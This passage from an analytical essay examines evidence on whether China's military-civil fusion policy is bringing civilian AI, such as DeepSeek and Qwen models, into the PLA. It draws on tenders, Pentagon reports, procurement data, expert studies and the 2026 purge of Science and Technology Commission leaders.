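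Tenders are the most plentiful evidence. In an October 2025 report carried by TechCentral, Reuters said it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens that called for DeepSeek over six months and found that private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province whose computing equipment relies mainly on Huawei chips. Cheung and Lau took its success as a sign that traditional suppliers could not meet the demand. One company is weak evidence for that, especially since 100 Trust's clearance for classified projects helps it compete with state-owned rivals.

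Later tenders are more detailed. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick described an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another PLA unit wanted DeepSeek in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick's claim that the PLA was "actively adopting" such models is too strong, because the evidence consists of requests. They also cautioned that the documents could not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

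In November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report by two US House committees that described more tenders. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarized them. The earliest tender, from October 2024, was for models from the Beijing developer Zhipu for use on a military office network. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence. Both this notice and a March 2025 notice that McFaul and Bresnick described use the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may concern the same project. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

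Research papers and patents show what military scientists are trying out. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose how to respond to small, low-flying targets. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same work. Reuters could not verify this. Cheung and Lau cite complaints from other military researchers about unstable advice, overly aggressive choices of target and tests on very small samples.

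Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

A US State Department spokesman told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders cannot confirm this, because anyone can download the company's model and the PLA does not need its consent to use it. The House committees alleged that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not report what the visitors discussed.

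DeepSeek, Alibaba, the robot maker Unitree and the defence conglomerate NORINCO did not answer Reuters' questions about military use, and Huawei declined to comment. Nvidia said that small quantities of old, second-hand chips would not enable anything new, and that using restricted products for military purposes without Nvidia's support would be "a non-starter".

There is much less evidence of actual use. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour, but the launch does not show that troops have received it. The most direct testimony comes from a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute in Shenyang who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters.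 He said in 2025 that his team was already using DeepSeek, though for aeronautical research and not in combat.

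## How well the effort works, and why analysts disagree

Analysts who call military-civil fusion effective can mean that civilian companies and universities now get military work, that the PLA gets better AI sooner than it otherwise would, or that the policy itself is the reason. There is good evidence that access to military work has widened, much less that the PLA's AI has improved as a result, and very little on what the policy contributed. For example, an aircraft designer's use of DeepSeek at work is evidence that civilian AI reaches China's defence industry, but it does not prove that military-civil fusion put it there or that the PLA will get better aircraft.

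Chinese planners also wanted to save money. In *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms* (2019), Lafferty traced the strategy largely to worries about cost. Military and civilian institutes were getting separate grants for similar research. In May 2016 the head of a defence finance institute at the PLA's National Defense University warned that state funds alone could no longer support major advances. Lafferty could not establish whether fusion had saved any money, because China publishes so little about its defence spending. But Chinese experts still wrote about savings as a hope, and he took this as a sign that they had few results to cite.

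### The Pentagon's broad view

The US Department of Defense, in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), calls fusion a "far-reaching system" meant to put companies, universities and laboratories to work on modernising the PLA. This is the department's annual report to Congress. For AI, it lists five main channels:

- conferences
- research funding programmes
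- industry associations
- key state laboratories
- industrial parks

According to the department, the PLA uses these channels to ensure that academic and commercial AI researchers give "robust, continuous support" to military projects. The department supports this strong claim with no example of a commercial AI breakthrough that reached a weapon this way. A conference can introduce an officer to an engineer, but that is only a first step toward a military project. The department may hold classified evidence.

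It also uses the term "fusion" very broadly, describing espionage against American technology as probably "central" to the strategy. By that definition, almost anything the PLA obtains from outside its own laboratories counts as a success for fusion, even if no Chinese civilian helped develop it. Analysts who count only cooperation between Chinese civilians and the military will find less fusion and judge it less successful.

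The department was less impressed by the products. At the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024, Chinese companies showed a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that could control accompanying drones, truck-mounted drone launchers, and aircraft that could release swarms. The department described the AI features as either claims about the future or modest abilities for narrow tasks. Unmanned systems advertised as using AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or provide a lot of other input. The department's best example of AI in use was hacking by groups tied to the Chinese state, which had used AI to scout networks and deceive people. Chinese commercial AI has improved considerably since 2024, so the airshow is a poor guide to what the PLA could build today.

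An analyst can worry about fusion and still find its products unimpressive. An American official reviewing a chip export needs to know whether the buyer could pass the chips to the PLA, and that risk exists even if most attempts at cooperation fail. The department warned of this risk, noting that many Chinese developers that buy American components also have ties to the PLA or to fusion programmes.

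Ha (2026), at the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, assessed in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* that China was likely improving its ability to mobilise civilian resources for military purposes. However, a government that is good at mobilisation, such as requisitioning ferries in a crisis, may still struggle with technology transfer, such as getting a start-up's software into a command system.

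Lafferty found that Chinese writers often took the United States as their model for military-civil fusion, because they believed that drawing on civilian industry had greatly reduced the cost of the US military.

### Reluctant officials and rival agencies

Lafferty's account of how fusion worked in practice is much less favorable than the Pentagon's. He drew on Chinese officials and scholars, who had been listing its failings for years. Many local officials waited for their superiors to solve problems, a habit critics summed up as "no action, no initiative, no self-reliance". Others put local interests first, as if fusion mattered only to Beijing or the army. An annual report overseen by two government ministries found that some people took any contact between soldiers and civilians as proof of success.

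The arms makers had been producing civilian goods since the start of Deng's reforms, and Lafferty considered this the only solidly established part of the strategy. Many of them carried on with it and made little effort to bring civilian technology into their military work. This differs from the 2017 AI plan's goal of two-way transfer, because a factory can make both tanks and motorcycles without sharing research with anyone.

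Nobody had the authority to force the parties to cooperate. A 2010 directive on weapons research and production gave management duties to at least 20 institutions. In 2012 the government created a coordinating group of 23 military and civilian departments, all of the same rank, so the group could not settle disputes between its members. The industry ministry's office for promoting integration could pass on information and make introductions, but it had no power over the higher-ranking agencies that ran the research institutes. Xi complained that officials were not pursuing the work intensely enough.

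Lafferty thought the Integrated Development Commission offered a credible way to overcome the obstacles. Most of his evidence about those obstacles dates from before the commission's founding in 2017, so it helps explain why Xi created the commission but shows less about how well it works. Some of his Chinese sources were also arguing for stronger central leadership, which gave them a reason to emphasize the disorder.

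Chinese officials blamed the trouble on a poor understanding of fusion and called for better education, but Lafferty thought the complaints pointed to conflicting incentives between national and local officials. If he was right, a powerful commission would not help unless it changed what local officials and managers stood to gain from cooperating.

### What the contract records changed

In award notices from 2023 and 2024, nontraditional vendors won almost half of the AI contracts that went to repeat winners. This no longer fits the older literature's description of a nearly closed defence market, in which state-owned companies received the overwhelming majority of contracts and others faced barriers that were often insurmountable.

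Open purchasing has probably grown too. Lafferty reported that the PLA had put more than 1,000 projects of all kinds out to competitive bidding in each of 2016 and 2017, through a procurement website opened in January 2015. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 awards in two years for AI-related goods and services alone. The figures are not strictly comparable, because CSET defined AI broadly and included some purchases made without competition. Even so, the PLA now seems to advertise about as much AI work as it once put out to competitive bidding on that website for all equipment.

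The newcomers have mostly entered at the lower end of the market. McFaul and colleagues still saw "high barriers to entry", and the PLA historically chose a state-owned supplier for most major weapons without inviting competitors. Other companies are kept out by security clearance requirements and by the minimum company age set in many tenders.

About 78% of the winners received only one AI contract in the two years, while 25 organizations took 23% of all contracts. The average order for a nontraditional vendor was about $170,000, and a single order of that size cannot sustain a company. Bidding may still be worthwhile, because registered military suppliers can receive government subsidies and a better reputation. The large number of one-time winners could mean that the PLA is trying out many companies or that most of them cannot win more contracts, but the notices do not contain enough information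 to tell which.

### Problems that new suppliers cannot solve

Wider access does not guarantee better military AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) studied the difficulties that Chinese defence experts saw. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16.

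Many of the experts believed that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. They were worried about several things:

- how the PLA collects, manages and analyses its data
- a lack of high-end sensors
- weak military standards and testing
- network security, and communications during intense fighting
- AI systems that commanders could not trust, which might escalate a war, kill civilians or hit China's own forces

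A civilian company can do little about most of these problems. It may have an excellent object-recognition program, but it lacks the sonar recordings or radar data needed to adapt the program to submarines or aircraft. Only the military can supply those, and it has good reasons to keep them secret. The complaint about standards is especially awkward for the planners because the State Council had asked for common military and civilian standards in the 2017 AI plan, yet experts still found military standards inadequate years later.

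Bresnick warned that the views in the articles might not match reality, since some of the authors had no access to secret programmes. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he also treated recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. That is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it can lead a reader to mistake an ordinary research proposal for an admission of failure. Several of the problems, including cyber security and trust, also trouble the US military.

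The articles also predate the PLA's first requests for DeepSeek and similar models. Such models can translate documents, answer questions and write code, so they may have eased some of the difficulties in analysing data, but they do not provide better sensors or a realistic way to test a weapon.

A lack of computing power also limits the effort. The Department of Defense reported that a shortage of advanced chips still held back China's AI sector in 2024, although companies had found ways around export controls. DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Closer cooperation could help the PLA get some of these chips, but it would not increase the total supply.

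### Whether the policy deserves the credit

McFaul and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear" whether Beijing's promotion of fusion had caused the trends in their data. In their conclusion, they went slightly further and suggested that efforts to expand AI purchasing beyond the traditional suppliers "may be yielding results". The more cautious statement is better supported, because the dataset begins in 2023 and contains no earlier period for comparison.

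Some details do suggest that the policy had an effect. Of the 243 nontraditional vendors in the study, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, as Xi was making fusion a national strategy. Beijing Magicode, a company with three contracts, sells combat simulators from a Beijing industrial park named after military-civil fusion. McFaul and colleagues also regarded the drone maker Tengden, with its provincial backers, as a model of what the government wanted from the strategy.

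However, China's civilian technology industry also grew rapidly in those years, and many of these companies might have appeared without any fusion policy. McFaul and colleagues did not claim to know why the founders started them. The sample also leaves out companies that failed or never won a second contract, so it cannot show how many of the start-ups the policy encouraged were unsuccessful.

China's military market began opening to private companies before Xi's national strategy and well before the Integrated Development Commission, so it is hard to say how much either added. The PLA opened its procurement website two months before Xi's March 2015 speech, and earlier reforms had already allowed private companies to supply some goods and services. Government policy of some kind must still have mattered, because private companies could not enter this market until officials let them in.

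The link to fusion policy is even weaker for language models, because downloading open models and using American ones to train military systems do not require a fusion office. The PLA could therefore get much better AI in the next few years even if fusion achieved nothing.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies with and without fusion support, or the same kinds of contracts before and after 2015. Drones may be a good place to start. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes data from China's civilian drone makers and research institutes as a "treasure trove" for assessing the future of the country's military technology.

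### The purge reaches the Science and Technology Commission

Caixin noted that by August 2026 the Science and Technology Commission's first two directors, Liu Guozhi and Zhao Xiaozhe, had lost their places in the national academies without an official announcement. Liu had been a prominent advocate of military AI, and Bresnick quotes him calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" for China to overtake its competitors.

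On 29 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee confirmed the Politburo's earlier decision to expel Zhao from the Party. The full Chinese text of the communiqué, published on the PLA's news website, lists him among sixteen people the CMC had investigated. They include Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the two senior CMC members whose investigations became public in January. Another is Liu Qingsong, whom the Department of Defense had listed at the end of 2024 as political commissar of the Eastern Theatre Command, the headquarters responsible for operations against Taiwan. The purge has therefore reached far beyond the people who manage research.

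The published charge against all sixteen is "serious violations of discipline and law". The communiqué does not mention AI or military-civil fusion, or describe what any of the sixteen did. It does not name Liu Guozhi, so the reason for his removal from the academy is unknown. Neither man's fall can be taken as a judgment on the Science and Technology Commission's work.

The Party says the campaign's strict discipline has removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military", according to Xinhua's English text of the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). This could plausibly help fusion. If officers had been selling contracts or favouring friends, removing them would give companies with good products but no connections a better chance. But the communiqué contains no evidence that corruption had kept such companies out, and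 punishing individuals does not remove the rules that protect state-owned suppliers.

The purge could also slow the effort. Buying from an unknown company is risky for an officer, because the product may fail and investigators may later ask why he chose it. After a purge, the safe choice is to delay the decision or buy from a large state-owned supplier. Lafferty's sources already complained that officials waited for instructions, and fear of investigation would probably make that worse. The Science and Technology Commission may be especially exposed, since part of its job is to connect the military with new partners. This argument is based on incentives, and there is no direct evidence of a slowdown.

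The available measures of progress do not show a collapse. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, summarised the Department of Defense's findings as "simultaneous disruption and progress". The department concluded that China was still advancing toward its military goals for 2027, despite the purges and continuing investigations in the military and the defence industry. Its assessment, published on 23 December 2025, predates the announcement about Zhang Youxia and so does not account for the most senior removals.

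Public AI purchasing was also growing in the latest figures, with the value of AI-related awards from May to December rising from $162.8 million in 2023 to $183.2 million in 2024. However, the series stops more than a year before Zhang's fall. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* covered a December 2026 estimate by a Washington defence consultancy that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. Spending on that scale makes a general halt in procurement unlikely, but the estimate is less useful for judging AI. A few warships cost more than all the AI contracts in CSET's data, so a delay in small experimental orders would hardly show in the total.
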